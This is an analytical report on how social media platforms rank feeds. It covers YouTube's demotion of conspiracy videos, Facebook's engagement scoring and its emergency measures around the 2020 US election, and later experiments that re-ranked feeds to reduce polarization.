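Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid (2020), in *A longitudinal analysis of YouTube's promotion of conspiracy videos*, tested the claim from outside the company. Every day from October 2018 to February 2020, they collected the next 20 recommendations from the latest videos of more than a thousand popular news and information channels, more than 8 million in total. A classifier then used each recommended video's title, transcript and comments to estimate how likely the video was to be promoting a conspiracy theory. About 78% of the videos it flagged were conspiratorial, and it caught 86% of the conspiratorial videos.

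Conspiracy videos made up almost 10% of these recommendations at their peak in late 2018 and briefly fell to 3% in mid-2019. Faddoul and his co-authors considered this mostly consistent with YouTube's figures. But when they gave more weight to recommendations beside popular videos, which more people see, the share reached its low in May 2019 and then rose. By early 2020 it was only 40% below its level when YouTube announced the change.

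The audit doesn't directly refute the 70% figure, because YouTube measured watch time, its borderline category is not the same as conspiracy theories, and its measurement stopped in October 2019. But the rebound does suggest that a single figure from a good month is weak evidence that a change will last. YouTube had also done best on the examples it had named in public. Flat-earth, miracle-cure and 9/11 videos were rarely recommended, while videos about prophecies, QAnon and aliens building the pyramids were still being recommended.

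The audit used no viewing history, so it could not show what YouTube recommended to believers. Bisbee, Brown and colleagues studied 361 real users in November and December 2020 and found that YouTube was more likely to recommend videos about the legitimacy of the US election to those who doubted its result. The sample was not representative, but one would expect this result from a system designed to match videos to interests.

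In *YouTube Recommendations and Effects on Sharing Across Online Social Platforms*, Buntain, Bonneau and colleagues (2020) compared how often people linked to YouTube videos on Twitter and Reddit before and after the January 2019 announcement. Links to videos classed as conspiratorial declined on both platforms, but links to the wider output of conspiracy-oriented channels increased on Reddit. These channels may have switched to milder videos that escaped the classifier, or YouTube may have begun recommending the next most similar videos. The study can't distinguish these explanations, and without a randomized comparison it can't rule out the effects of other changes at the same time.

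### How a proxy fails

In each case the company wanted something it could not observe, such as a worthwhile conversation or an accurate video, so it ranked content by a proxy it could observe. A proxy can go wrong in two ways that need different remedies.

Comments are an imperfect proxy for value even before anybody changes their behaviour, because people comment on posts that infuriate them as well as posts they value. Even if comments are a decent sign of value on average, a feed that searches thousands of posts for the ones likely to get the most comments will pick up plenty of the infuriating ones. The proxy becomes less reliable once creators learn what the ranking rewards and make more of it, as BuzzFeed and the Polish party did.

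The best evidence of mismatch comes from Twitter. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 806 American users installed a browser extension in February 2023. The extension collected the first ten tweets that the engagement ranking would have shown each user and the ten newest from accounts they followed. The researchers shuffled the two sets together and asked users about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

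Tweets in the ranked feed were angrier than the newest tweets, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostile to the other political side, by 0.24. Users wanted the ranked tweets very slightly more overall, by 0.06, but wanted the ranked political tweets less, by 0.18. These effects are modest, but they come from comparing two feeds for the same person, so they are not simply a result of whom people follow. They also fit Facebook's experience that engagement was most misleading for political and health posts.

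Replies may be a large part of the problem. For *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues asked 715 American users of X in autumn 2024 about their basic values, such as caring, tradition or achievement, and used a language model to label the values in their feeds. The values in posts from accounts people followed had an average correlation of 0.30 with their own, but the values that the ranking amplified had a correlation of −0.15. People liked and reposted posts that matched their values, but this was much less true of replies, and for Democrats the relationship between replies and values was slightly negative.

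That would make sense if people reply in order to argue, while the ranking counts each reply as strong evidence that they want more of the same. The researchers had only 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, and they say the explanation still needs a causal test. If the explanation is right, MSI's 30 points for a comment were a bigger mistake than its five points for anger.

### Signals that held up

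Platforms can still rank by signals other than engagement, and Cunningham and colleagues collected several cases in which such signals worked. When YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but within three months it had recovered and overtaken that of a comparison group. In 2022 Facebook trained a model on small signs of displeasure, such as clicking the X in the corner of a post. Ranking with this model raised the share of posts that people said were worth their time by 3.3% and cut "viral inflammatory content" by 8 to 10%. In Facebook's 2020 test of a roughly chronological feed, the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by 70%, probably because the feed dropped the quality terms along with the engagement predictions.

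Surveys are harder for creators to manipulate than comments. A creator can ask followers to comment, but the platform chooses survey recipients at random, so the creator doesn't know whom to ask. Buttons such as "report" and "block" are more vulnerable because anyone can press them, and some people do so to suppress their opponents' posts. Platforms limit how much these signals count.

But a survey answer is still a proxy, and people may not want what the platform hopes they want. Milli and colleagues re-ranked each person's roughly 20 tweets by whether the person had said yes, no or indifferent to seeing more like them. The top ten were less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the ten that Twitter had chosen. However, hostility fell almost entirely because the re-ranking removed attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common, and fewer tweets from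 the other side appeared. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell sharply without this extra tilt towards the reader's own side.

The experiment used only 20 tweets per person, and the engagement ranking had already picked half of them, so there was little civil disagreement to promote. A platform with thousands of candidate posts might do better. It might also do worse, because creators could adapt to the new ranking, which they had no time to do in the experiment.

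Quality rules can also reduce the reach of useful posts. Facebook demotes "engagement bait", meaning posts that beg for likes or comments. *How to Avoid Lower Priority for Smoking Cessation Support Content on Facebook* found that posts helping people quit smoking reached fewer of a page's fans when they used those techniques, and Facebook made no exception for public health.

One platform at the workshop summed up its experience as "a narrow scope works". It could reduce unwanted messages from strangers to teenagers, but found it very hard to raise general well-being. This difference in scope is probably the main reason YouTube's record looks better than Facebook's. Recommending fewer flat-earth videos is a limited task that trained people can check. Facebook had the broader goal of improving human relationships, and used the number of comments as a measure.

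### After January 2025

Facebook eventually cut the engagement weights for political posts in 2021, after user surveys and criticism of its role before the Capitol riot. Backstrom said that for sensitive topics, the drawbacks of engagement signals outweighed the benefits.

In January 2025 Meta, Facebook's parent company, reversed course. In *Our Approach to Political Content*, it now promises to treat political posts "more like other types of content", and to recommend some from accounts that people don't follow. Meta says it made the change because it does not want to come between people and posts they may find valuable. This principle is fair, but engagement is a poor way to find those posts if Facebook's users resemble the Twitter users Milli and colleagues surveyed.

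Meta announced the change together with the end of its fact-checking programme, which got much of the attention. Tech Policy Press argued that the ranking change mattered more, because fact-checking had always been tiny. Ranking affects every political post, while one estimate counted 302 fact-checks in the United States in January 2020.

YouTube has been steadier than Facebook. In March 2021, it extended its reduction of borderline content to every country where it operates. Its goal, still on its site in mid-2025, is to keep views of borderline content from non-subscribed recommendations below 0.5%, though it warns that the level may go up and down. The Center for Countering Digital Hate found misleading weather videos recommended beside other misleading weather videos, which suggests that the reduction still misses some categories.

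Facebook's newest approach is to ask users directly what interests them. Your Algorithm, launched in October 2026, lets people add or remove interests through a chatbot prompt (Hutchinson, *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*, 2026). People who mark a post "interested" or "not interested" may also get follow-up questions to answer in their own words. Postoria's *Facebook's Your Algorithm* (2026), a guide for marketers, notes that language models interpret these answers alongside viewing and engagement data, and that Meta has published no formula for how much the answers count.

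This could help with mismatch, since a person can explain that they replied to a post because they hated it. But usually hardly anyone uses such controls. Most platforms at the workshop put usage in the low single-digit percentages, and an internal Meta document from 2021 found that only 0.72% of people chose to hide like counts when they had to turn the setting on themselves. When Facebook hid the counts by default, 35% left them hidden.

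Reminding people to update their preferences may give them feeds they like better. Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Compass*, tested a browser extension that lets people describe what they want from YouTube Shorts, a feed of brief videos. Some of the 15 participants got prompts while they scrolled, and the others had to remember to update their preferences. Over ten days, those with prompts revised their preferences 11.5 times on average, compared with 0.14 times for those without. By the end, people with prompts wanted to see 49% of the videos in their feeds, and those without wanted to see 20%.

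## Facebook's emergency ranking measures around the 2020 US election

Facebook set no end date for MSI. For the US presidential election of November 3, 2020, it prepared to change its objective temporarily, with 63 measures that it could turn on in a crisis and turn off afterward. Staff called them "break the glass" measures. Some changed the order of posts in News Feed, while others slowed comments, invitations and group recommendations.

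Much of what the public knows about Facebook's emergency ranking measures comes from the congressional investigation into January 6, 2021, when supporters of Donald Trump attacked the US Capitol to stop Congress from confirming his defeat. The January 6th Committee's *Social Media & the January 6th Attack on the U.S. Capitol* (2023), a 122-page staff draft based on internal company documents and interviews, is the most detailed account available. It does not have the standing of the committee's 800-page final report, which included very little of the draft's evidence, according to Fresh Air.

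### A score for every publisher

The best-known measure used a "news ecosystem quality" (NEQ) score. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, 2020) describes it as a secret score that Facebook gave each news publisher, based on signals about the quality of its journalism. The score normally had only a minor effect on the feed. In the formula with an added value term, NEQ would be v, and Facebook usually kept λ small.

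In the days after the vote, employees showed Mark Zuckerberg that false and misleading stories about discarded ballots and miscounted votes were among the most popular news on the site. He agreed to give more weight to news ecosystem quality (NEQ) scores, Facebook's internal ratings of news publishers. The change started on November 7.

Facebook could have made the change earlier. According to the January 6th Committee's staff, Zuckerberg held it back in October because he worried about altering which news sources people saw just before an election. The concern was reasonable, since promoting some publishers and demoting others a week before a vote might influence the result and would certainly draw accusations of doing so. But the delay also had a downside. By November 7, the first "Stop the Steal" group, which claimed that Democrats were stealing the election, had already gained more than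 360,000 members in under a day before Facebook removed it.

Employees told Roose and his co-authors that CNN, NPR and The New York Times became much more visible after the change, while Breitbart on the right and Occupy Democrats on the left became less visible. However, a study by Bandy and Diakopoulos, cited in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024), found no substantial change in views of five prominent outlets. The employees may have been describing a short spike, or gains at outlets outside those five.

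NEQ was a sensible target in one respect, since as much as 70% of the content from Facebook pages that attacked the election's legitimacy came from publishers with low scores. But the score applied only to news publishers, so adjusting their ranking would not have changed the reach of Trump, the most successful person casting doubt on the election. He alone wrote 47% of the posts in Facebook's daily top tens, measured by views, between October 1 and January 6.

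### What else was behind the glass

Several measures relied on software that estimates whether a post breaks the rules. Facebook deleted posts automatically only when the software was correct about 95% of the time, and at that setting it caught about 1% of hate speech. Catching even 10% would have meant being correct less than 25% of the time.

Suppose there are 1,000 hateful posts. The strict setting catches about ten and deletes perhaps one harmless post. The looser setting catches 100 but also flags more than 300 harmless posts, which is far too many to delete.

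One measure demoted posts in proportion to their estimated chance of being hate speech, so a post with a 10% chance lost 10% of its ranking score and a post with an 80% chance lost 80%. An employee estimated that demoting posts at low levels of certainty could reach up to 20 times as much hate speech as deletion. In April 2020, Zuckerberg limited these demotions because they might reduce MSI, Facebook's points for comments and other interactions. He later allowed them at full strength, but only in an emergency.

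Other measures used cruder signals. A "virality circuit breaker" slowed the spread of links to unfamiliar websites. Facebook also demoted posts containing phrases associated with claims of voter fraud, which presumably caught some posts debunking those claims. It stopped recommending groups created in the previous 21 days because its software was poor at classifying groups less than two or three weeks old. It also limited each user to 100 group invitations a day, down from a limit that may have been as high as 2,250.

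| Measure | Start | First withdrawal | After January 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More weight for NEQ in News Feed | November 7 | December 10 | January 13 to February 16 |
| No recommendations of pages with low or no NEQ | October 22 | December 10 | Returned until February 16 |
| Demotion of voter-fraud phrases | November 5 | November 30 | Returned for two new false claims, until January 30 |
| Demotion of people who repeatedly shared falsehoods | November 5 | December 3 | January 14 to 29 |
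| Demotion in proportion to the chance of hate speech | October 20 | December 3 | Returned until late January |
| No recommendations of political groups | October 20 | None | Became permanent |
| No recommendations of new groups | October 4 | None | Became permanent |

Facebook phased in many of these measures in steps. The demotion of likely hate speech, for example, began at 25% strength and reached full strength eight days later. This approach is cautious, but it makes the effects harder to measure because several measures were changing at the same time.

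The available figures for individual measures are rough. Facebook normally boosted some posts from groups in the feed, and removing that boost from groups it considered unfit to recommend cut views of misinformation and other violations by 4.4%. The committee's staff write that demoting people who repeatedly shared falsehoods may have cut views of misinformation by 42%. But in the slide reproduced beside this claim, Facebook attributes the fall to a measure from late September. The measure the staff describe began on November 5, so the 42% figure seems to belong to a different one. The slide also shows that misinformation's share of all views in groups stayed flat, so some of the fall may just reflect people seeing fewer group posts of every kind.

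The measures also left gaps. Facebook had no rule against falsely claiming that someone had stolen an election, so after removing the first Stop the Steal group, it usually waited for successor groups to break other rules before acting. It counted 321 such groups by the end of November and acted against 43. Just 0.3% of their members sent 30% of the invitations. The limit on invitations stopped 400 members of the original group on November 4 and 250 the next day, but some organizers evaded it by using several accounts.

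### Taking the measures away

By early December, Facebook's metrics for violent incitement had returned to their pre-election levels, and the company set December 8 as the target for ending the emergency. It cut the extra NEQ weight to 75% on December 1, 50% on December 3, 25% on December 8 and zero on December 10. According to the committee's staff, Facebook withdrew at least 34 of the 63 measures. An Associated Press story in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021), based on documents from former Facebook employee Frances Haugen, put the number at up to 22. The staff's count is probably better because they had a fuller list of the measures and their dates.

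Some employees wanted to keep what they called the "nicer news feed", but Guy Rosen, Facebook's head of integrity, told reporters, "There has never been a plan to make these permanent." A spokesman repeated this when Facebook confirmed the withdrawal in December, according to a New York Times report reprinted by Deccan Herald. Senator Richard Blumenthal asked Facebook to keep its protections until Georgia's Senate runoff elections on January 5. Facebook's leaders decided that a state election didn't qualify, because the measures were for national events that threatened to overwhelm the company's normal processes.

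Facebook's way of deciding that the emergency had ended was flawed, though it's fair to give an emergency measure an end date. The company watched for incitement, but millions of people still believed that the election had been stolen, and Trump was still telling them so. Samidh Chakrabarti, who led the team behind the measures, had proposed a working group to study the "torrent" of posts attacking the election's legitimacy. Chakrabarti said Rosen refused because even studying the problem would "just create momentum and expectation for action".

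On December 8, an employee noticed that Facebook had mistakenly switched off three emergency measures early, including a freeze on comments in groups where many comments were hateful or violent. The company chose not to restore them, partly because the error was "not likely to be obvious".

Critics often say that Facebook ended the measures to protect its growth, and there is good evidence of this pressure in the case of the limits on groups. The invitation limit reduced accepted invitations by 16% to 29% and new group memberships by 3% to 5%. In February 2021, the growth team "urgently" asked for an end to all the emergency limits on groups. Facebook's analysts had found no significant reduction in the harms they cared most about, though they acknowledged that the invitation limit seemed to slow fast-growing problem groups.

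Another experiment shows how a drop in use could keep Facebook from accepting a ranking change. Facebook asked users whether posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world" and trained a model to predict their answers. Demoting posts that users were predicted to call bad made objectionable content less visible, but people also opened Facebook less often. Facebook approved a second version, which demoted more posts, but each less strongly. This version left more objectionable content in the feed but didn't reduce use.

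The growth explanation is weaker for NEQ. Roose and his co-authors reported that nobody was sure how a permanent change would affect time spent. Politics may have mattered more. Committee investigators say in Just Security's *Insider's View of the January 6th Committee's Social Media Investigation* that supporters of bold measures met resistance more often for political reasons than for explicitly financial ones. Facebook had long feared angering Republicans, and a score that lowered Breitbart's ranking was bound to anger them. Rosen denied that political concerns or reduced usage had led Facebook to shelve other projects.

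After the attack on the Capitol, Facebook restored many of the measures. The extra NEQ weight returned only on January 13, a week after the attack, and lasted until February 16. The committee's staff write that nobody will ever know what would have happened if the measures had stayed in place through December. They also conclude that poor moderation and inconsistent policies contributed more to January 6 than recommendation algorithms did.

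After the crisis, Facebook kept a few of the changes: the two permanent limits on group recommendations, a demotion for political videos from low-NEQ news pages, and a version of its hate-speech demotion. It did not return to the nicer news feed, and people soon saw less news overall. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) found that reactions to posts from 40 news organizations fell by 78% over those years, while reactions to other pages rose.

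### What happened to false posts

In *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook*, González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues (2024) studied the roughly one billion posts from US adults that were reshared at least once between July 2020 and February 2021. Most of their analysis concerns 12.1 million posts with at least 100 reshares, of which fact-checkers had rated about 114,000 false.

Daily views of these false posts fell from around 50 million in July to almost zero just before the election. They jumped the day after the vote, fell in late November, and rose again in December as Facebook withdrew the measures. The number of widely shared false posts grew about tenfold in early to mid-December, which isn't normally a busy time for politics.

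The December rise is the best evidence that the measures had been limiting the spread of false posts. But nobody randomized the measures, and the earlier decline began in July, about three months before the first ones in the table. Facebook must also have been doing something else, or people were posting different things. The academics on the team asked Meta for more details of the measures but did not get them. The team's definition of a false post also complicates the evidence because it relies on fact-checkers' ratings, which could themselves lead Facebook to demote a post.

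The jump after election day also casts some doubt on the measures' effectiveness, since many of them had been running for weeks. But three of those aimed most directly at false election stories, including the NEQ change, started only between November 5 and 7. The researchers suggest that the existing measures either were poorly suited to the new falsehoods or could not keep up with them.

Ordinary users started 89% of the widely shared false posts. Facebook's standing penalties for repeat offenders applied to pages and groups, so individuals could keep sharing falsehoods with their friends. The news ecosystem quality (NEQ) score had the same weakness, because most users' posts contain no link to a publisher.

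### Was the comparison fair?

While Facebook was changing its feed, academics and Meta researchers were running experiments on it. In one, Guess and colleagues (2023) compared the ranked feed with a chronological one. According to Iyer's *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (2023), Facebook recruited volunteers in August 2020 through invitations at the top of their feeds. From September 24 to December 23, a randomly chosen group saw the newest posts first, while the others kept the usual ranking. All participants were invited to answer five surveys.

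The share of content from untrustworthy sources was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological feed. Cunningham and colleagues report the same result as a 70% rise in the chronological feed, using the ranked feed as the baseline. People with the chronological feed saw almost half as much uncivil content, spent much less time on Facebook, and showed no significant change in political polarization, knowledge or turnout. Guess and colleagues concluded that algorithms "may not be the root cause" of phenomena such as rising polarization.

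The emergency measures changed the ranked feed partway through this experiment, and the paper did not report them. Bagchi and colleagues objected that the comparison therefore did not use Facebook's normal ranked feed. They used a different Meta dataset to count views of links to more than a thousand news outlets, and classified the outlets with ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. Untrustworthy outlets' share of news views was about 24% lower between November 3 and March 8 than in the months before and after. Ratings from another service, NewsGuard, gave similar results.

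A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. If the chronological feed has 100 untrustworthy posts, the ranked feed has 59. If the measures cut the ranked feed's figure by 24% for the whole experiment, normal ranking would have given 59 ÷ 0.76, or about 78 posts, still 22% fewer than the chronological feed. But the extra NEQ weight was in force for only 33 of the experiment's 90 days. If the 24% cut applied only on those days, normal ranking would have given about 65 posts, or 35% fewer. The measures would account for the ranked feed's entire advantage only if they had cut its figure by about 41% throughout.

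So the objection probably makes the finding smaller without reversing it. But the calculation assumes that the two teams' figures are comparable, and they are only loosely so. Bagchi and colleagues counted links to news outlets, while Guess and colleagues counted all posts from sources that had repeatedly shared falsehoods. According to Iyer, links to political news made up 3.9% of what US adults saw on Facebook at the time.

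The 24% estimate compares one period with another and has no control group, so changes in the news could have affected it. Bagchi and colleagues suggest that a surge in election falsehoods may have made the measures' effect look smaller than it was. The NEQ change was also in force for only about 67 of the 125 days in their period. An average over all four months can't show whether untrustworthy outlets recovered during the gap from December 10 to January 13, which would be a useful test.

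Guess and colleagues had acknowledged in their paper that a different ranking system might have given different results. Guess also co-authored the study by González-Bailón and colleagues, which does take the measures into account. In that study, the researchers argue that Facebook's ordinary ranking policies did not change much during the election, as far as they could tell, and that the emergency measures went well beyond those policies.

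The experiment had limits unrelated to the emergency measures. The volunteers' friends kept their ranked feeds, so the algorithm still influenced which posts those friends reshared. The volunteers were also unusually heavy Facebook users. In a companion experiment, the control group spent 73% more time on Facebook each day than the average US monthly user.

Science, which had published the paper, responded to the objection with an editorial by its editors, *Context matters in social media* (Thorp and Vinson, 2024). The editors wanted to attach a more prominent caution to the original conclusions, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*. The criticism seems right on this point, because a reader who wants to know what Facebook's algorithm does in a normal year needs to know that Facebook had changed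 it for the election.

### Removing the sources altogether

Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026) tested a more direct change in a later paper from the same collaboration, *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*. They first measured how much content all active US adults saw from sources that repeatedly published misinformation. Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, who studies how misinformation spreads on these platforms, gives the details in an article republished by the University of Technology Sydney.

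Across 231 million Facebook accounts, untrustworthy sources supplied 1.1% of what the median user saw. But about 53 million accounts (23%) received nearly 80% of the content from these sources. For the most exposed 2.5% of accounts (almost six million), untrustworthy sources supplied around 60% of the political and social content they saw from pages and groups.

The researchers then removed these sources' posts from the feeds of half of nearly 16,000 consenting users for three months around the election. Exposure to the sources in the feed fell by about 70%. For each platform, the researchers measured ten outcomes, including belief in false claims, ability to tell true claims from false ones, polarization and trust in the media. They detected no change in any of them, even among people who had previously seen untrustworthy content most often, although the estimates for that group were less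 precise.

The researchers assigned people at random and chose the outcomes in advance, so this is strong evidence against the popular idea that cleaning up someone's feed for a few months will noticeably change what they believe. In the companion experiments, neither removing reshared posts nor showing people about a third less from politically like-minded sources had a detectable effect on polarization. Garrett (2026), in *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions*, followed two large panels of Americans and also found no significant link between using Facebook, Twitter, YouTube or Instagram and getting worse at telling true claims from false ones.

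The treatment was small, however, removing on average about three of the 250 posts that a Facebook user viewed each day. Users could still hear from friends, television or the president that the election was stolen. Facebook's emergency measures further reduced the difference between the treatment and control groups, because they were already reducing untrustworthy content for the control group. If the 24% estimate is right, the experiment removed about a quarter less while the measures were in force than it would have in a normal month.

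It also removed only sources that Meta's fact-checkers had caught at least twice. Rizoiu cites an estimate that unflagged misleading vaccine posts had 46 times the total impact of those that fact-checkers caught. The estimate covers only vaccines, but it suggests that a feed without those sources could still contain a lot of misleading material.

Relying on volunteers is a more common weakness. People who agree to let researchers alter their feeds and survey them may be more trusting than most, and may include few committed election deniers. Weighting the results can correct for measured differences such as age or ideology, but not for willingness to help Meta with its research.

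Even a perfect sample of this size could miss rare effects. Suppose, for illustration, that these sources pushed one person in 5,000 toward violence. We would expect one or two such people in the group of about 8,000 with cleaner feeds, too few for any survey to detect, but about 46,000 among 231 million accounts. The staff who designed the emergency measures worried about incitement and fast-growing groups at least as much as about average opinion, so we can't tell from the experiment whether their measures made anyone safer.

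Three months may also be too late to undo a feed's earlier effects. PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* reports that the researchers who ran the recent X experiment suspect that a person's first exposure to an algorithm has a lasting effect on their behaviour. Someone who already follows partisan accounts because of the ranking won't unfollow them when the ranking stops.

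An experiment on individuals also doesn't measure changes in what publishers post. Clementson (2026) writes in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* that debates about platforms tend to neglect this effect of ranking. Hiding a publisher from 8,000 people barely reduces its traffic, but raising the weight of NEQ for the whole country could remove a large part of it. If the change were permanent, the publisher might alter its stories. Facebook's longest run with the extra weight was 34 days, which is probably too short to show whether publishers would do this.

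Nobody can repeat these experiments under the same conditions. In *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?*, Munger points out that Facebook and Instagram have changed dramatically since 2020, so it is unclear how far the results apply to their current feeds. The treatment also depended on the US fact-checking programme that Meta has since ended. Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues say that their intervention "is no longer possible" in the US, and that exposure to falsehoods could rise considerably.

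## Re-ranking feeds by social value

Guess and colleagues could test a chronological Facebook feed in 2020 only because Meta agreed to supply it. Researchers can now change feeds without the platform's help if participants consent and use a web browser with an extension installed, a small program that can alter a web page before it appears on the screen. This lets researchers test rankings that no platform offers, including ones that score every post for a quality such as civility toward the other political party.

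Most of the evidence comes from two experiments with American users around the 2024 election. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski et al., 2024) tested one kind of re-ranking on X for ten days. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker et al., 2026) compared five kinds on Facebook, Reddit and X over six months.

### Between the server and the screen

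Both teams' software works in roughly the same way.

1. Someone opens a feed, and the platform sends a batch of posts in its usual order.
2. The extension catches the batch before the page displays it and sends the text to the researchers' server.
3. Classifiers on the server, some of them large language models, score the posts for the chosen value.
4. The server moves posts up or down. In some versions it also deletes posts, or adds new ones from a stock that it has collected and scored in advance.
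5. The extension passes the new batch to the page, which displays it like any other.

Re-ranking has to happen while someone waits for a page to load. Piccardi's team used a small, fast classifier to pick out the political posts and had GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, score only those. That still added about three seconds when people first opened the feed. Stray's team limited its ranking software to half a second. Both experiments also sent the control group's posts to the server and returned them in their original order, so the delay affected everyone equally. Nearly three-quarters of Piccardi's participants said afterward that they had noticed no effect on their experience of X.

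The extension usually receives 50 posts or fewer, which the platform's own ranking has already picked from a much larger pool. A useful post in 400th place never reaches the researchers' server, so methods that need more good material have to bring it in from elsewhere, as three of Stray's five methods do.

### Turning a value into a score

Both teams wanted to reduce affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel toward their own political side and toward the other. Software can't measure that gap in a post, so each team needed a rubric.

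Piccardi's team took eight attitudes from earlier research on threats to democracy:

- dislike of the other party's supporters
- support for undemocratic practices
- support for partisan violence
- support for undemocratic candidates
- opposition to cooperation between the parties
- distrust of people in general
- unwillingness to mix with the other side
- rejection of facts that favour the other side

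The language model decided whether a post expressed each one, and a post with four or more counted as hostile.

A hypothetical post might read, "They're lying about the jobs figures again. I wouldn't want one of them next door, and nobody on our side should cut a deal with them." It scores four because it expresses dislike, rejection of facts, unwillingness to mix and opposition to cooperation. "The governor's budget is cruel and will close two hospitals" is also angry but might score zero, because it attacks a policy. The server then pushed each hostile post down by its position times its score times ten, so a post in third place with a score of four would drop 120 places. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that the team removed nothing because "there might be censorship concerns". But the median participant viewed only 94 posts a day, so for most readers a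 drop of 120 places isn't very different from removal.

Stray's team put more emphasis on promoting good posts. Several of its methods use bridging content, which people on opposing sides of a divide are likely to value. Bridging-based ranking moves such content up. X's Community Notes uses the same principle for corrections.

One of the five methods, Diverse Approval, applies this definition literally. A language model rates from 1 to 5 how "valuable, interesting, and engaging" a post would be to an average Republican and to an average Democrat. The lower rating is the post's score and must be at least 3, so a post with ratings of 5 and 1 fails even though its average is 3. No Republicans or Democrats rate the posts themselves, and the team did not systematically check the model's ratings against people's opinions.

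Two other methods use "bridging" in a looser sense, scoring how something is written rather than who would approve of it. Both rely on Perspective API, a Google service that scores comments for qualities such as toxicity. Uprank Bridging averages the scores for reasoning, personal stories, affinity, compassion, respect and curiosity. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic also subtracts points for qualities such as insults, threats, stereotyping and moral outrage.

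That difference would matter for the evacuation notice. Republicans and Democrats would presumably both value it, so it should score well under Diverse Approval. But it contains no personal story or expression of curiosity, and Perspective's definition of fearmongering includes deliberately arousing alarm about an issue. A classifier that distinguishes warnings from scare stories might not penalize the notice, but a ranking designed to calm political arguments could still push an emergency message down.

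### Five rankings, one election

The remaining two methods bring in outside posts. Challenging Stereotypes replaces the most political fifth of a feed with posts that contradict expectations about the parties, such as a report that Texas produces more solar energy than California. Add News inserts posts from 95 news outlets that two rating services consider reliable. These posts make up at most 15% of the feed, with half selected from moderate outlets and a quarter from each side. These two methods and Diverse Approval came from a competition judged by a panel of academics. The team chose the two Perspective methods itself, with some funding from Jigsaw, the Google unit that runs Perspective.

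More than 250,000 people started the screening survey, and recruitment cost over $400,000. Of these people, 9,386 completed the first survey and kept the extension for at least a week. The team randomly assigned 2,729 people to the control group and 1,300 to 1,450 to each method. It surveyed them when they joined, just before the election, and just before the inauguration in January 2025. The last survey had 3,739 respondents. The six months include recruitment and at least two weeks with unaltered feeds, so people had used the new rankings for about three to four months by the last survey.

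Across all five methods, the index of affective polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations. A randomly chosen person with an altered feed would be less polarized than a randomly chosen person from the control group about 50.8% of the time. Participants rated their own party's supporters about 40 degrees warmer than the other party's on a 100-degree scale, and that gap shrank by about 1.5 degrees. Part of the change came from people feeling cooler toward their own side, which is not clearly an improvement.

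| Method | Polarization (SD) | Reported experiences (SD) | Facebook (min/day) | Reddit (min/day) | X (min/day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | −0.19 | +0.15 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | −0.22* | +0.48* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | −0.14 | +0.36* |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | +0.01 | −0.51* |
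| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | −0.04 | +0.19 |

\* Statistically significant at the 5% level.

Only two methods reduced polarization significantly on their own. Comparing the two Perspective methods, demoting hostile posts may matter more than promoting kind ones, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Diverse Approval, the purest form of bridging in the experiment, had the smallest estimated effect.

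People also reported worse experiences on the platforms. The survey asked whether, in the past two weeks, they had made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, seen something that affected them negatively or seen something bad for the world. The combined score fell by 0.038 standard deviations, mostly because of Challenging Stereotypes and Add News. Stray and colleagues suggest that news can be upsetting, that people may dislike having their assumptions contradicted, and that posts from strangers may have displaced ones that people valued.

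The experiment detected no change in most of the other preregistered outcomes, including well-being, empathy for the other side, support for partisan violence, beliefs about the other side's support for violence, and knowledge of the news. Weekly in-feed questions about anger and sadness also showed no effect, though few people answered them. Trust in other people, a secondary outcome, rose slightly. Add News, which was designed mainly to teach people about current events, reduced polarization but did not detectably improve their knowledge of the news.

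With ten main outcomes, one or two could appear significant by chance. After a strict correction for this, the polarization result would no longer be significant, but the finding that experiences got worse still would be. However, all five polarization estimates are in the same direction, and four of the methods mainly aimed to reduce polarization.

### Did engagement suffer?

The paper claims less polarization "without Sacrificing Engagement" in its subtitle, and the project's announcement, Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, makes the same claim in its title. The paper reports that time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit, and rose by 0.32 on X.

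Participants spent little time on these sites in the browsers that the team could track, about 5.6 minutes a day on Facebook, 3 on X and 1.8 on Reddit, so these small changes are larger in relative terms. Time on Facebook fell by about 7% and on Reddit by about 11%, while time on X rose by about 11%. Facebook would almost certainly notice a 7% loss, given that its growth team had fought the emergency limits on groups.

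The pooled figures may also be wrong. They are supposed to cover all five methods, but they match the paper's separate estimates for the two Perspective methods almost exactly, for both time and total engagement. A simple average of the five estimates gives a loss of 0.29 minutes on Facebook, a loss of 0.12 on Reddit and a gain of 0.13 on X, which is less than half the reported gain.

The claim is best supported for the two methods that significantly reduced polarization, because neither detectably changed the total time people spent on the three platforms. That would reassure a regulator more than it would reassure Facebook, since each method cut time on Facebook by nearly 7% and Facebook earns nothing from time spent on X. Diverse Approval didn't reduce time on Facebook but cut time on X by about 17%.

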